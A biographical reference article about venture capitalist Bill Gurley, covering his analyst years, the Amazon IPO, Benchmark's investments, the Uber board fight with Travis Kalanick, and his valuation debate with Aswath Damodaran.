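# Bill Gurley: Wall Street analyst, Benchmark venture capitalist and BG2 co-host

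## From engineer to Wall Street analyst to venture capital, 1989 to 1999

Bill Gurley (born 1966) is an American venture capitalist. He trained as a computer engineer, then spent four years in the 1990s writing research on technology stocks for investment banks. In 1999 he joined the Silicon Valley venture capital firm Benchmark, where his best-known investment was the ride-hailing company Uber. He has written about technology and finance since the mid-1990s under the title *Above the Crowd*, and in recent years has argued publicly about how governments should regulate artificial intelligence. He helped a bank win and sell Amazon's first share offering, later sat on the boards of start-ups that hired such banks, and then became a critic of how banks price those offerings.

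A sell-side analyst works for an investment bank, follows a group of companies, and publishes earnings forecasts and share ratings for the bank's investor clients. In *Legendary Investor Bill Gurley on Investing Rules, Finding Outliers*, Gurley told Ferriss that clients who value the research send their trades through the bank, which makes money on the trading. These clients, mutual funds and other investing institutions, make up the buy side, and their own analysts keep their conclusions private. An initial public offering (IPO) is a company's first sale of shares to the public. The company hires banks to gauge large investors' interest, settle on a price, and allocate the shares before trading opens. The banks keep a percentage of the money raised.

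Venture capital comes earlier in a company's life. Outside investors such as pension funds and university endowments commit money to a venture capital fund for a fixed term, often about ten years, and the fund buys stakes in young private companies. Many of those companies fail, so the fund depends on a few large successes, which it turns into cash when they go public or a bigger company buys them. A general partner is a member of the venture firm who chooses the investments, often sits on the companies' boards and shares in the fund's profits.

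### Compaq and business school

Gurley earned a degree in computer science at the University of Florida in 1989 and an MBA at the University of Texas at Austin in 1993. In between, he was a design engineer at Compaq in Houston. In the biography on his site, Gurley (2008) lists among his projects the 486/50, a personal computer with a fast Intel chip of the day, and Compaq's first multiprocessor server. Summaries of his career also list an earlier job in technical marketing in the embedded-processor division of the chipmaker AMD. That job was probably short. Gurley told Vogelstein, in *An Interview with Venture Capitalist Bill Gurley, MBA ’93*, that he interviewed at IBM and Compaq after graduating and took Compaq's better offer, and his roughly two years there fill most of the gap before business school.

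Gurley's work at Compaq was mostly debugging. When a new machine failed in testing, he told Ritholtz (2021), in *Transcript*, the problem went to a small group that worked between the hardware designers and the software testers. The group attached a probe to the processor to watch the signal on every pin, then traced the software failure to the event on the motherboard that caused it. Sometimes they chilled the machine. If the fault disappeared, they looked for a signal that was rising at the wrong speed. Shipping often had to wait until they found the cause, and the engineers worked up to 18 hours a day.

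In 2021 Gurley remembered all this as fun. Speaking to Ritholtz (2026) in *MiB*, while promoting a book about finding a career one loves, he emphasized the boredom instead. He said Compaq brought out a new PC with each generation of Intel chips, his third project looked much like the first two, and he did not want to be doing the same thing in 30 years. The accounts are compatible, though the later one suits the book's argument. In each interview, he said he had started buying shares in his spare time. He read Peter Lynch's *One Up on Wall Street*, opened a trading account on Prodigy, an early online service, and bought stock in the software company Borland because he used its programming tools every day.

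At business school he noticed that the press kept quoting a handful of technology analysts, especially Dan Benton and Rick Sherlund at Goldman Sachs. He asked them for a meeting, got one, and told research directors at other banks that he would be in town to see the Goldman team. This led to about ten meetings and one job offer, from Al Jackson, the research director at CS First Boston (later Credit Suisse First Boston).

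### CS First Boston and the Dell call

Jackson's department planned to have Gurley cover passive components, an obscure corner of the electronics industry. Two weeks after Gurley arrived, Charlie Wolf, who covered personal computers, said he wanted to retire and teach more. Gurley spent a weekend writing an assessment of the PC industry and begged Jackson for Wolf's job. He got it and began covering Dell, Microsoft and his old employer Compaq, while Wolf stayed on part-time as a mentor.

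He also asked the bank's salespeople to find him clients who would spend half an hour or more telling a new analyst what they wanted, and he held 20 of these conversations before starting the job proper. He told Ferriss that the clients cared less about a buy or sell recommendation than about analysis that made them see a company differently. Clients' opinions also decided an analyst's standing. The magazine *Institutional Investor* polls the buy side on which analysts helped them most, and Gurley made its All-America Research Team in 1995 and 1996. He concedes that luck played a part. The three leading PC analysts, including Wolf, all left the field within about a year, and the other two gave him the financial models they had built. He also copied the idea of a weekly fax to clients from one of them, David Korus, and his fax grew into *Above the Crowd*.

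His reputation with investors rested above all on Dell. Michael Mauboussin, who covered food companies on the same floor and later became a well-known writer on investing, gave Gurley two books on return on invested capital. The measure is a simple ratio:

return on invested capital = after-tax operating profit ÷ capital tied up in the business

Two hypothetical PC makers each earn $5 million a year. One has $50 million invested in factories, parts and unsold machines, so its return on capital is 10 percent. The other needs only $5 million of capital, so its return is 100 percent. The second company can pay for rapid growth out of its own earnings, but an analyst who looks only at profit will miss this advantage.

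Gurley ran the calculation for every PC manufacturer he covered. Dell built each machine to order, so it had very little money tied up in inventory, and its return came out at about 20 times the rest of the industry's. Mauboussin did not believe the figure at first. Dell's shares were trading at only six times earnings because the company had lost money on a currency trade and some of its laptops had caught fire. Gurley rated the stock a strong buy, the only time he used that rating. By his account, other analysts were telling clients to sell at the time.

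He says the shares then rose a hundredfold. He gives that figure from memory, and it must span much longer than the time he covered the stock, since he stopped following PC makers when he changed banks in 1996. His reasoning is sounder than the figure. He had used a tool that his competitors were not using to find a cause of Dell's advantage that would outlast the two one-off problems holding down the share price.

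### Deutsche Morgan Grenfell and the Amazon IPO

After three years, Gurley was ready to leave research. He told Ritholtz in 2026 that he was in the office at ten one night, stopped outside the corner offices of the bank's longest-serving people, and asked himself the question he had asked at Compaq. He also expected PC coverage to merge with coverage of larger computer makers such as Hewlett-Packard, which he thought dull. He had been interested in venture capital since business school, though it had seemed hard to get into then. He was close to taking a buy-side job at the fund manager Capital Group when Frank Quattrone called.

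Quattrone was the leading technology banker of the period. In 1996 he left Morgan Stanley to set up a technology group at Deutsche Morgan Grenfell, the investment-banking arm of Deutsche Bank. According to Celarier in *Technology Banking*, nearly everyone expected Morgan Stanley's technology business to follow him. It did not, so the new group had to win clients from a rival that was still strong. Quattrone asked Gurley what he wanted to do in the long run, and Gurley said venture capital. Quattrone offered to move him to Silicon Valley and introduce him to every venture capitalist he knew if Gurley would work as an analyst a little longer. Gurley also asked to cover internet companies instead of PCs, and Quattrone agreed.

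An analyst with a following was valuable to a bank in that position, because a company choosing a bank for its IPO had reason to care who would write about its shares afterwards. In January 1997 Tech Monitor reported that shares in the browser company Netscape had fallen 18.5 percent in a day after cautious notes from Gurley and an analyst at another firm. Gurley expected quarterly results in line with forecasts or slightly better, but he thought the share price already reflected them and saw trouble ahead in the market for business software.

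Gurley worked for Deutsche Morgan Grenfell when Amazon went public. Amazon (1997) named the bank as lead manager in the announcement of 14 May 1997, with Alex. Brown and Hambrecht & Quist as co-managers. CS First Boston was not among the underwriters. Short biographies often leave his employer at the time unclear, and his own mentions the offering in the same sentence as the companies he covered at CS First Boston. In 2021, when Ritholtz placed him at CS First Boston for the offering, Gurley objected that the question had skipped about four years.

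A lead analyst's work on an IPO began well before the sale. Gurley had made a couple of trips to Seattle to see Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, and knew him fairly well by the time Amazon invited banks to compete for the business in what bankers call a bake-off. Gurley and Quattrone's team presented at the offices of Kleiner Perkins, the venture firm that had backed Amazon. As Gurley recalls it, they went after Morgan Stanley and before Goldman Sachs. The winning bank's analyst would typically check the company's story, forecast its earnings, and explain both to the bank's sales force and to institutions that might buy shares. After the offering, the analyst would start publishing research on the stock.

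Tom Alberg, an Amazon director at the time, said in the Acquired podcast episode *The Amazon IPO with original Amazon Board Member Tom Alberg* (2016) that a little-known technology group beat the two most prestigious banks on Wall Street because of Quattrone and Gurley themselves. The directors thought the people who would work on the deal mattered more than the name of the bank.

They were selling an unusual company. Amazon's sales had grown from $511,000 in 1995 to more than $15.7 million in 1996, but it had lost $5.8 million that year, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Net Bookshop Amazon.com Files to Sell 2.5 Million Shares in IPO*. The first plan was to sell 2.5 million shares at $12 to $14. Befumo (1997) wrote in *Amazon.com Debuts* that strong demand led the underwriters to raise this to 3 million shares at $18. The stock opened at $29.25 on 15 May and closed at $23.50. Amazon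 had raised $54 million, but at the closing price the shares were worth $16.5 million more, a gain that went to the investors who had received them rather than to the company. Such gaps between the offer price and the market price later became Gurley's main complaint about IPOs. Alberg recalled that Amazon's stock was back at about the offer price in late June.

### Analysts who rated what their banks sold

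Gurley's role on Amazon was normal for 1997, but it involved a conflict of interest. Investors expected sell-side analysts to try to be right, while the banks earned large fees from the companies those analysts covered. An analyst who had helped win an IPO could hardly tell clients that the shares were a poor buy without embarrassing the bank and risking its next fee. Companies knew this and could favor a bank whose analyst already liked them.

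On 28 April 2003, after the technology crash of 2000, ten large firms settled with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the New York attorney general Eliot Spitzer and other authorities. The SEC's *Ten of Nation's Top Investment Firms Settle Enforcement Actions* (2003) lists $487.5 million in penalties, $387.5 million in surrendered profits, $432.5 million for independent research and $80 million for investor education, about $1.4 billion altogether. The firms neither admitted nor denied the charges. They also had to separate research from investment banking. Analysts could no longer join pitches for banking business, their pay could not depend on banking revenue, and someone from the legal or compliance department had to sit in on many of their conversations with bankers.

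The SEC's complaints concerned conduct from about mid-1999 onward, after Gurley had left research, but his part in the Amazon bake-off was clearly the kind of work the settlement stopped. He told Ritholtz that bankers and analysts spent far more time together before the "Spitzer wall" went up.

In December 2025 the SEC agreed to end that settlement's remaining terms for the banks, and a federal court has since approved the change, according to FINRA's *Global Research Analyst Settlement Retirement*. FINRA, the brokerage industry's own regulator, still polices analysts' conflicts of interest under a 2015 rule. The banks argued that this rule lets each firm manage conflicts through its own barriers and policies, while the settlement often required a chaperone, according to Ropes & Gray's *SEC Agrees to Ease Long-Standing Research Analyst Restrictions on Major Banks* (2025). In a statement carried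 by Mondo Visione, SEC commissioner Mark Uyeda said the old terms had discouraged research on smaller public companies.

### Hummer Winblad, then Benchmark

Quattrone kept his side of the bargain, and Gurley stayed only 13 months. Through Quattrone's introductions, Gurley began sitting in on Benchmark's Monday partner meeting about once a quarter to talk about where the industry was heading. His first offer, however, came from Ann Winblad, co-founder of the venture firm Hummer Winblad. Hempel (2013) reported in *A different kind of tall tale* that Bill Gates put in a good word for him there. Gurley was so eager to get into venture capital that he accepted without learning much about how the firm worked.

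Hempel and Vogelstein both date Gurley's move to Hummer Winblad to 1998, but the second half of 1997 fits the other evidence better. Quattrone left Morgan Stanley in 1996, and 13 months from the middle of that year leads to the summer of 1997. Gurley's four years on Wall Street, counted from his MBA in 1993, end at the same point. Techdirt's *Bill Gurley Jumps to Benchmark Capital* is dated 13 March 1999, and Vogelstein says Gurley spent 18 months at Hummer Winblad, which would put his start there around September 1997. Had he started in 1998, he could not have reached Benchmark before July 1999. The earlier date also means that Gurley can have covered Amazon as a public company for only a few months.

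Gurley left Hummer Winblad over its structure. He told Ritholtz it was a traditional firm, where the founders took more of the equity and had more say than younger partners. Benchmark offered him an equal share of profits and an equal vote from the first day. Asked in 2016 what he would do differently, he said he would probably have gone straight to Benchmark. Techdirt called the move something of a surprise and said Hummer Winblad would lose publicity, because Gurley was one of the few technology columnists the site's writer always felt the need to read.

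So he brought an audience with him, along with acquaintances that few new venture capitalists could match. Bezos later became a large investor in Benchmark. Ben Rosen had taken a similar path earlier, going from semiconductor analyst in the 1970s to co-founder of a venture firm and chairman of Compaq. The Dell method was harder to apply to start-ups, because a company with hardly any revenue has no meaningful return on capital to calculate. But the question behind it still applied. Gurley told Ferriss that an investor has to form a view of where the world is going and also work out what the current price already assumes, because a correct opinion that everyone shares earns nothing.

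By 1999 analysts were having to justify prices for internet companies with no profits and sometimes barely any sales, a task Gurley avoided by leaving Wall Street when he did. He has said he was glad to have begun thinking as an investor by then, though the prices still made him anxious. He joined Benchmark a year before the Nasdaq peaked.

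## Investing at Benchmark and the fight over Uber

Benchmark was four years old when Gurley arrived in 1999. Its partners usually lead a start-up's first large round of funding from professional investors, and one of them joins the start-up's board. Hempel reported that the firm had six full-time partners in 2013. It had no marketing team and, unlike the larger venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, no specialists to help its start-ups with tasks such as recruiting.

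### An equal partnership

Benchmark's equal split drew Gurley away from Hummer Winblad, where the founders took more. Every Benchmark partner gets the same share of the firm's profits and of its yearly management fee, which is a percentage of the money in its funds, according to Mathews (2023), in *From his new home in Austin, legendary VC Bill Gurley opens up*. A partner who stops finding good companies therefore lives off the others' work. Gurley told Mathews that staying at the top of the business takes "insane, remarkable hustle", and he gave the equal split as one reason he stayed out of the fund Benchmark raised in 2020.

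The split also gives partners a reason to work on each other's companies. In the fall of 2012, Gurley flew to New York for a dinner about an online retailer that his younger partner Matt Cohler had backed. He had written a presentation about the business.

Gurley sat on 11 boards in early 2013. He told Ferriss that Benchmark takes a board seat whenever it invests and usually becomes the largest shareholder on the board, so it runs short of partners' time before money, since nobody can do the job well at 20 companies.

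Gurley calls missing Google the biggest mistake of his career. Larry Page and Sergey Brin pitched to Benchmark when they had about 25 employees. One of the partners asked what it would take to close a deal at once, and Page named a valuation of $120 million before the new money. Benchmark did not pursue it, and by Gurley's account other investors invested at $80 million. He remembers good reasons for caution: Page and Brin, former PhD students who had never been chief executives, insisted on running the company, Yahoo's shares had fallen to $10, and the search company Excite was going bankrupt. His memory of the market must be wrong, because Kleiner Perkins and Sequoia invested in Google in June 1999, when internet shares were still booming, and Yahoo did not fall that far until 2001.

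Gurley concluded that turning down a winner costs an investor far more than backing a failure, because an investor can lose only the money put into a deal but may make thousands of times as much. Benchmark's partners later began asking in meetings what could go right.

### Marketplaces and other companies

Many of Gurley's investments were in online marketplaces and other consumer services. Marketplaces charge for bringing buyers and sellers together. In a restaurant marketplace, for example, more restaurants attract more diners, who attract more restaurants, which makes it hard for a rival to catch up. Benchmark had seen how valuable this could be with eBay. It invested $6.7 million in 1997, and within two years the stake was worth more than $5 billion, according to Skift's *Video interview* (2013).

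OpenTable, a restaurant booking service, went public in 2009, and the travel company Priceline bought it in 2014 for $2.6 billion. Grubhub, a food-ordering service, went public in 2014. Just Eat Takeaway bought it in 2021 in a deal valued at $7.3 billion when announced, then sold it less than four years later for $650 million. Zillow, a property site that earns much of its revenue from estate agents' advertising, went public in 2011 and became the most visited site of its kind in the United States.

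Other companies did well for early investors and badly for people who bought later. In 2013, Benchmark led a $12 million round in Stitch Fix, which sends customers clothes chosen by its stylists and software. The company went public in 2017 at $15 a share. Its shares passed $100 in early 2021 and had fallen below $5 by 2023. Nextdoor, a social network for neighborhoods, went public in 2021 by merging with a listed shell company in a deal that valued it at about $4.3 billion. Within about a year, its shares had fallen more than two-thirds from the deal price.

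Not every company reached the stock market. HackerOne, which Benchmark backed in 2014, connects businesses with outside security researchers and pays them for the flaws they find. It was still private in 2023, when Mathews listed it among the companies taking up Gurley's time. HackerOne's *Bill Gurley*, a page that mentions his 2026 book, still includes him in its leadership. Vessel failed. Jason Kilar, the former head of the streaming service Hulu, founded it to sell early access to online video. It opened to the public in 2015, and Verizon bought it the next year and shut it down.

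### Backing Uber, 2011 to 2016

OpenTable's success led Gurley to look for other industries where a network could put idle capacity to use. He told the journalist Kara Swisher, in an interview excerpted in All Things VC's *What was Uber like when Benchmark Invested?*, that Benchmark had met several taxi start-ups. The partners decided against taxis because prices were fixed, the industry was regulated and a few companies dominated it. They agreed to pay attention if anyone tried the idea with town cars (chauffeured sedans booked in advance), and they cold-called Uber when it appeared.

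Benchmark did not avoid taxi regulation this way, because San Francisco and California regulators had ordered Uber to stop operating in October 2010, four months before the firm invested. Uber had kept operating.

Fortune (2014) reported that in February 2011 Benchmark led an $11 million round that valued Uber at $60 million, including the new money. If Benchmark bought the whole round, it got roughly 18 percent of the company. Gurley joined the board.

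Uber was then a limousine service that cost more than a taxi. Gurley advised Travis Kalanick, its co-founder and chief executive, on a cheaper version. "He really pushed us to lower the price", Kalanick told Hempel, so that no competitor could undercut Uber. Lower fares also bring more riders, which keeps drivers busy and encourages more of them to join. But the lower fares put Uber in direct competition with taxis, the market Benchmark had wanted to avoid.

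In 2013 Gurley said Uber was probably the fastest-growing company Benchmark had ever had. The firm invested again that August, but far less than it needed to keep its ownership percentage (Fortune, 2013). In June 2014 a new round valued Uber at about $17 billion. Gurley credited Kalanick: "What he has done with the company is the key point." A month later Gurley published an essay arguing that Uber's market was much larger than the existing taxi business.

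In May 2016 an Uber officer asked the directors and large investors to approve changes to the company's charter and to its voting agreement, a contract that committed them to vote for one another's board nominees. The board would grow from eight voting seats to eleven, and Kalanick alone would choose who filled the three new ones. Around 1 June, Benchmark agreed as a shareholder and Gurley signed as a director. In its *Verified Complaint* (2017), Benchmark argued that the changes would have failed without its votes, which would mean that Gurley could have stopped them.

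### Kalanick's resignation

On 19 February 2017 Susan Fowler, a former Uber engineer, published an account of sexual harassment by her manager and of a personnel department that dismissed complaints or retaliated. Uber hired the former US attorney general Eric Holder and the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate. The same month Waymo, the self-driving car company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, sued Uber. It alleged that the engineer Anthony Levandowski had taken 14,000 confidential files before founding Otto, a start-up that Uber then agreed to buy for an estimated $680 million. A video of Kalanick berating a driver who had complained about falling pay also came out in February.

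In March the *New York Times* reported on Greyball, a tool Uber had used since at least 2014 to identify officials enforcing local transport rules. It showed them a fake version of the app with phantom cars so they could not catch drivers. In June reporters revealed that an Uber executive had obtained the medical records of a passenger whom an Uber driver in India had raped. Within a week Uber released Covington's recommendations. The first was to review and reallocate Kalanick's responsibilities.

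On 20 June two venture capitalists handed Kalanick a letter at a hotel in Chicago. BNN Bloomberg's *Two Uber board members, Huffington and Cohler, to depart* credits Cohler with helping to deliver it. The letter came from Benchmark, First Round Capital, Menlo Ventures, Lowercase Capital and Fidelity, which together held about 40 percent of Uber's votes and 28 percent of its stock. Fortune's *Read the Investor Letter That Gave Uber CEO Travis Kalanick a Kick* (2019) reproduces the text. The investors told Kalanick to resign immediately and permanently, give two of the three board seats he controlled to independent directors, support a search for a new chief executive, and hire a qualified finance chief.

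They could not vote Kalanick out. Axios' *Uber after Travis* pointed out that he controlled the board as long as his co-founder, Garrett Camp, and Uber's first employee, Ryan Graves, stayed on his side. By Kalanick's account, the visitors gave him a draft resignation letter and a few hours to sign it, and threatened a public campaign if he refused. This was less than two weeks after his mother's funeral. Benchmark's complaint partly supports his account of the threat. The firm wrote that it had held back from joining other shareholders in a public move against Kalanick because of what he promised that evening. He signed after insisting on removing a phrase that described the letter as a contractual undertaking.

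Gurley left the board the next day and Cohler took his seat. Sources told the Los Angeles Times (2017) that Gurley had led the push for the resignation.

### The Delaware lawsuit

When Kalanick resigned as chief executive, he lost the board seat that went with the job, so he appointed himself to one of the three seats he had gained in 2016. He had promised in his resignation letter to fill the other two with independent people whom nearly all the directors accepted, and to amend the voting agreement to match. When he received the amended agreement, he replied that he was "not ready to sign".

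Benchmark sued Kalanick on 10 August in the Delaware Court of Chancery, which specializes in company disputes. It alleged fraud, breach of contract and breach of his duties as a director. It mainly argued that he had obtained the three seats by hiding misconduct that would have made Benchmark refuse. The best-documented example concerned Otto. Uber had stated in the Waymo case that Levandowski told Kalanick in March 2016 that he had five discs containing Google information. Uber had also hired investigators to check what Otto's staff had taken from Google. According to Benchmark, Kalanick knew their interim findings before the June vote and kept them from the board. For the other scandals, Benchmark relied heavily on press reports and on its belief about what Kalanick knew.

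Benchmark asked the court to cancel the 2016 vote. Canceling the vote would have abolished the three seats and removed Kalanick from the board. Benchmark also asked the court to stop him from filling the two vacant seats until it ruled, and sought damages from him personally. If the fraud claim failed, Benchmark wanted the court to hold him to his June promises.

Kalanick replied that Benchmark had known of all the allegations when it approved the new seats and had kept supporting him until May 2017, according to Fortune's *Travis Kalanick Calls Uber Investor’s Lawsuit Against Him a ‘Public and Personal Attack’* (2017). He said the voting agreement required private arbitration of such disputes. In a further filing, his lawyers said he had resigned under duress and had turned Benchmark's $12 million into more than $7 billion, according to Fortune's *Uber Co-Founder Travis Kalanick Calls Benchmark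 Lawsuit a ‘Fabrication’* (2017).

Some shareholders sided with Kalanick. *Read the Letter Uber Shareholders Sent Benchmark* (Nusca, 2017) reproduces a letter from Shervin Pishevar, Ron Burkle and Adam Leber. They shared Benchmark's concerns about Uber but called the firm's tactics "ethically dubious". They asked Benchmark to leave Uber's board and sell at least 75 percent of its shares, and said they had buyers ready.

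At the end of August the judge sent the dispute to arbitration. No court ever decided whether Kalanick had defrauded Benchmark.

### SoftBank, the IPO and the return

The Japanese company SoftBank wanted a large stake in Uber, and the negotiations gave both sides a way to end their dispute. In November 2017 Benchmark agreed to suspend its suit so that the investment could go ahead. The deal closed in January 2018. SoftBank's group bought shares from existing holders at a price that valued Uber at $48 billion, 30 percent below its previous valuation, according to The Fiscal Times' *Benchmark Capital drops lawsuit against ex-Uber CEO Kalanick* (2018).

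Uber abolished shares with extra votes and greatly enlarged its board. Kalanick kept his own seat, but the whole board now had to approve his choices for the other two seats. These changes gave Benchmark much of the protection it had sued for. Kalanick also sold $1.4 billion of his shares, according to Business Insider's *Benchmark has dropped its lawsuit against Travis Kalanick*.

Uber went public in May 2019 under Dara Khosrowshahi, who had replaced Kalanick as chief executive. In its prospectus, Uber (2019) put the offer price at $45 and Benchmark's holding at 150.079 million shares, or 11 percent of the company before the offering. Benchmark dated its first investment to February 2011 in the complaint but gave no amount there, so the simplest calculation uses the $12 million in Kalanick's filing:

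150.079 million shares × $45 = $6.75 billion

$6.75 billion ÷ $12 million = about 563 times the money

This overstates the return, because Benchmark bought shares in later rounds too. Pishevar's group put Benchmark's total investment at $27 million, which probably includes those purchases. Benchmark had also sold about $900 million of stock in January 2018, according to Quartz. Including the later purchases and the sale gives $7.65 billion on $27 million, or about 283 times the money, before fees and the partners' share of the profit. That is probably the fairest estimate, though most of the gain was still unrealized. Uber's shares fell 7.6 percent on their first day, which cut the value of Benchmark's stake by about $500 million.

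Nearly all of Benchmark's Uber shares belonged to a $425 million fund it had raised in early 2011. At the offer price, the fund's shares were worth about 15 times the entire fund. Under the equal split, partners who had never sat on Uber's board stood to earn as much from them as Gurley did.

### Did the board act too late?

Benchmark apologized to Uber's staff for taking so long to act. "Perhaps the better question is why we didn't act sooner", it wrote in a letter reproduced in *Read Benchmark’s Letter to Uber Employees Explaining Why It’s Suing Former CEO* (Marinova, 2017). Critics can add that Uber had defied local taxi regulators since before Benchmark invested, and that the firm profited from the growth that followed. Benchmark also complained in 2017 that Uber had lacked a proper finance chief for more than two years, which Benchmark's own director on Uber's board must have known at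 the time.

In the board's defense, Gurley held only one of eight votes, and if Benchmark's account is right, Kalanick kept the most damaging facts from him. The investors also risked their standing with other founders, who could choose a more accommodating firm. Mark Suster of Upfront Ventures defended Benchmark's conduct as necessary corporate governance. No court held the directors liable. Carrier Management (2019) reported that in April 2019 a Delaware judge dismissed a shareholder's suit against Kalanick and other directors over the self-driving affair, which had cost Uber a $245 million settlement with Alphabet.

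Concealment can explain why Gurley did not know about the discs, and perhaps about Greyball, but not the 2016 vote to let Uber's chief executive choose three more members of the board that supervised him. A director could have seen the danger in that without knowing of any scandal. Once the scandals were public, however, Benchmark did what shareholders expect of a board, even though doing so hurt its reputation somewhat and it lacked the votes to force the result.

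Gurley has been more generous about Kalanick than his firm was in its court papers. Right after Kalanick resigned, Gurley wrote publicly that few entrepreneurs had had such a lasting effect on the world (SiliconANGLE, 2017). The fullest defense of the removal is the letter to Uber's staff, which carries only Benchmark's name. When Ferriss asked in 2023 what had changed after the Google mistake, Gurley listed Uber, Twitter and Snapchat among the investments the firm got right.

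## Above the Crowd: valuation methods, market warnings and the case against the IPO

*Above the Crowd* began as Gurley's weekly fax to investors. Fortune dates its start to 1994, which fits his years at CS First Boston. Macro Ops' *The Bill Gurley Chronicles* dates the oldest online post to 21 October 1996, when he was already at Deutsche Morgan Grenfell. The first readers were fund managers, and founders and other venture capitalists followed once it was on the web. The investor Brad Feld read an April 2016 essay on start-up funding twice within a day and told his own readers not to settle for a news site's summary. Gurley's archive lists only 11 later posts, some of them just announcements.

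### What a customer is worth

The lifetime value of a customer is the profit a company expects to make from that customer before he or she leaves. Companies compare it with the cost of winning a customer, and if the value is much higher, they often conclude that they should spend more on marketing. In its simplest form:

lifetime value = monthly margin ÷ share of customers who leave each month

A customer who brings in $10 of margin a month is worth $10 ÷ 0.05 = $200 if 5 percent of customers leave each month, but $10 ÷ 0.08 = $125 if 8 percent do. Fuller versions of this formula also discount later payments, since money that arrives in three years is worth less than money today.

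*The Dangerous Seduction of the Lifetime Value (LTV) Formula* (Gurley, 2012) gave ten reasons to distrust the way companies used this calculation. Gurley thought the most important might be that its variables affect one another. Suppose the company above pays $100 to win each customer and loses 5 percent of its customers a month, so it makes $100 on each. If it doubles its advertising, it has to bid more for the same space and attracts people who care less about the product. If the cost per customer rises to $130 and the monthly loss to 8 percent, the company loses $5 on each one. Raising prices also drives customers away, and better service keeps them but costs money. Gurley noted that many companies' presentations nevertheless showed every number improving as the business grew.

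He also accused marketers of understating the cost of gaining customers. A company that spends $1 million and gains 20,000 customers may report a cost of $50 each, but if half of them would have come anyway, it paid $100 for each of the others. Even an accurate calculation gives a company no lasting advantage, because any competitor can make the same calculation and buy the same advertisements. "You can't win a fight with a measuring tape," Gurley wrote. He suggested giving the money to customers as lower prices, though he still thought the formula useful for comparing marketing channels.

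The post contains little data, and his claim that customers won by marketing do worse on almost every measure is surely truer of some businesses than others. His point about rising costs has held up better. Digital Native's *Revisiting Lifetime Value and Customer Acquisition* (2022) returned to the post ten years later, when advertising on the big platforms had become more expensive and Apple's privacy changes had made it harder to measure. But the simple formula can also undervalue a customer, because it ignores how a new rider improves a service like Uber for everyone else.

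### The argument with Damodaran

Gurley's best-known public argument was about how much that effect was worth. When investors valued Uber at $17 billion in June 2014, Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, thought it was worth $5.9 billion.

Damodaran (2014), in *A Disruptive Cab Ride to Riches*, valued Uber as a taxi and limousine company. He estimated that people worldwide spent $100 billion a year on such rides and that this would grow by 6 percent a year. He assumed that Uber would win 10 percent of the market within ten years, keep 20 percent of each fare and turn 40 percent of that revenue into operating profit. He discounted the resulting cash flows at an initial 12 percent a year and subtracted a tenth for the chance that Uber would fail. He calculated that a $17 billion valuation would be justified only if the market were three times as large or Uber's share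 more than twice as high.

In *How to Miss By a Mile*, Gurley (2014) replied that a cheaper and better service makes its own market larger. As more people use Uber in a city, drivers spend less time waiting between rides, so Uber can cut fares without reducing drivers' hourly earnings. Pick-up times also fall, and the service spreads to suburbs where hardly anyone had ordered a taxi. His best evidence came from San Francisco, where Uber's founders, when first raising money, found an estimate of about $120 million a year for all taxi and limousine rides. By June 2014, Kalanick said, Uber's own business there was far bigger than that.

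Gurley assumed that the worldwide market for rides could grow to between three and six times Damodaran's figure. He then added part of what people spend on their own cars. One billion cars at $6,000 a year cost $6 trillion, and he supposed that services like Uber might replace 2.5 to 12.5 percent of this. In the case he thought more likely:

6 × $100 billion + 10% of $6 trillion = $1.2 trillion

Damodaran had given Uber a tenth of a $100 billion market, or $10 billion. Gurley argued that the opportunity could be 25 times as large, at $250 billion, or about a fifth of his $1.2 trillion market estimate. But he chose the multiple first and then worked out what share Uber would need to reach it. This showed that $250 billion was conceivable, but not that it was likely. He gave no date or valuation, and he acknowledged that being an investor and director might bias him.

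Damodaran (2014), in *Possible, Plausible and Probable*, said he loved Gurley's reply and would teach it. He accepted that Gurley knew far more about Uber, but thought a director could hardly avoid believing the best of the company. He regarded Uber replacing car ownership as a possibility and valued that possibility at $2 billion to $3 billion. His sharpest objection was that having the most drivers in New York does little for a rider in Miami, so different companies might win different cities.

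Damodaran also turned Gurley's story into a valuation of $53.4 billion, assuming a market only a quarter the size of the one Gurley thought likely. *The Uber Phenomenon*, a set of Damodaran's NYU Stern slides, includes his revised estimate of September 2015. By then he had raised his estimates of Uber's market size and share but lowered his estimate of its profit margin, partly because competition had made drivers more expensive.

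| | Total market | Uber's share | Value of Uber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damodaran, June 2014 | $100 billion | 10% | $5.9 billion |
| Gurley's more likely case, July 2014 | $1.2 trillion | about 20% | none given |
| Damodaran's version of Gurley's story | $300 billion | 40% | $53.4 billion |
| Damodaran, September 2015 | $230 billion | 25% | $23.4 billion |

Uber grew far beyond Damodaran's first forecast. His assumptions implied that customers would pay about $17.9 billion through Uber in the tenth year. Uber reported $162.8 billion for 2024, nine times as much. Nearly half of this came from delivery and freight, which neither man had counted, but customers paid $22.8 billion for rides alone in the last quarter of 2024, more than he had forecast for the full year. His profit forecast was much closer. Uber's operating profit of $2.8 billion was about twice what he expected, because its margin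 was 6 percent of revenue instead of the 40 percent he had assumed.

Uber is still far short of Gurley's $250 billion if only rides count. Its total bookings were $59.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to secwatch.observer's *Uber Q3 gross bookings up 20% to $59.8B* (2026), and rides made up about half. At that rate, rides come to just under $120 billion a year. Even if every ride had replaced a trip in a private car, that would be 2 percent of the $6 trillion.

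Gurley was much closer on the company's value, though. In *Uber Earnings*, the Morningstar analyst Szumski (2026) put a fair price at $76 a share, or about $160 billion for the whole company. Discounted at 12 percent a year, that comes to roughly $39 billion in mid-2014. Some of that value belongs to later investors, but $5.9 billion was clearly too low.

Damodaran's doubts about the network have also proved partly right. His 2015 slides listed strong regional rivals in China, India and Southeast Asia. Szumski now worries about Waymo, which has increasingly launched its driverless taxis in new American cities without Uber.

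### Warnings about start-up funding

Gurley was much less optimistic about start-ups in general. In October 2008, a few weeks after Lehman Brothers collapsed, Benchmark and other investors wrote to their companies, urging them to save cash, cut costs and start earning revenue. Poletti (2008), in *Tech startups make cuts amid downturn*, reported that Zillow, a Benchmark company, was among those that then made cuts. AVC's *Don't Shoot The Messenger* (2008), by the venture capitalist Fred Wilson, described some irritation at the warnings. Kara Swisher had pointed out that the people now urging thrift had overfunded the start-ups. Venture funding fell in 2009, but the crash had already happened when Benchmark wrote, so its letter was more sensible advice than a forecast.

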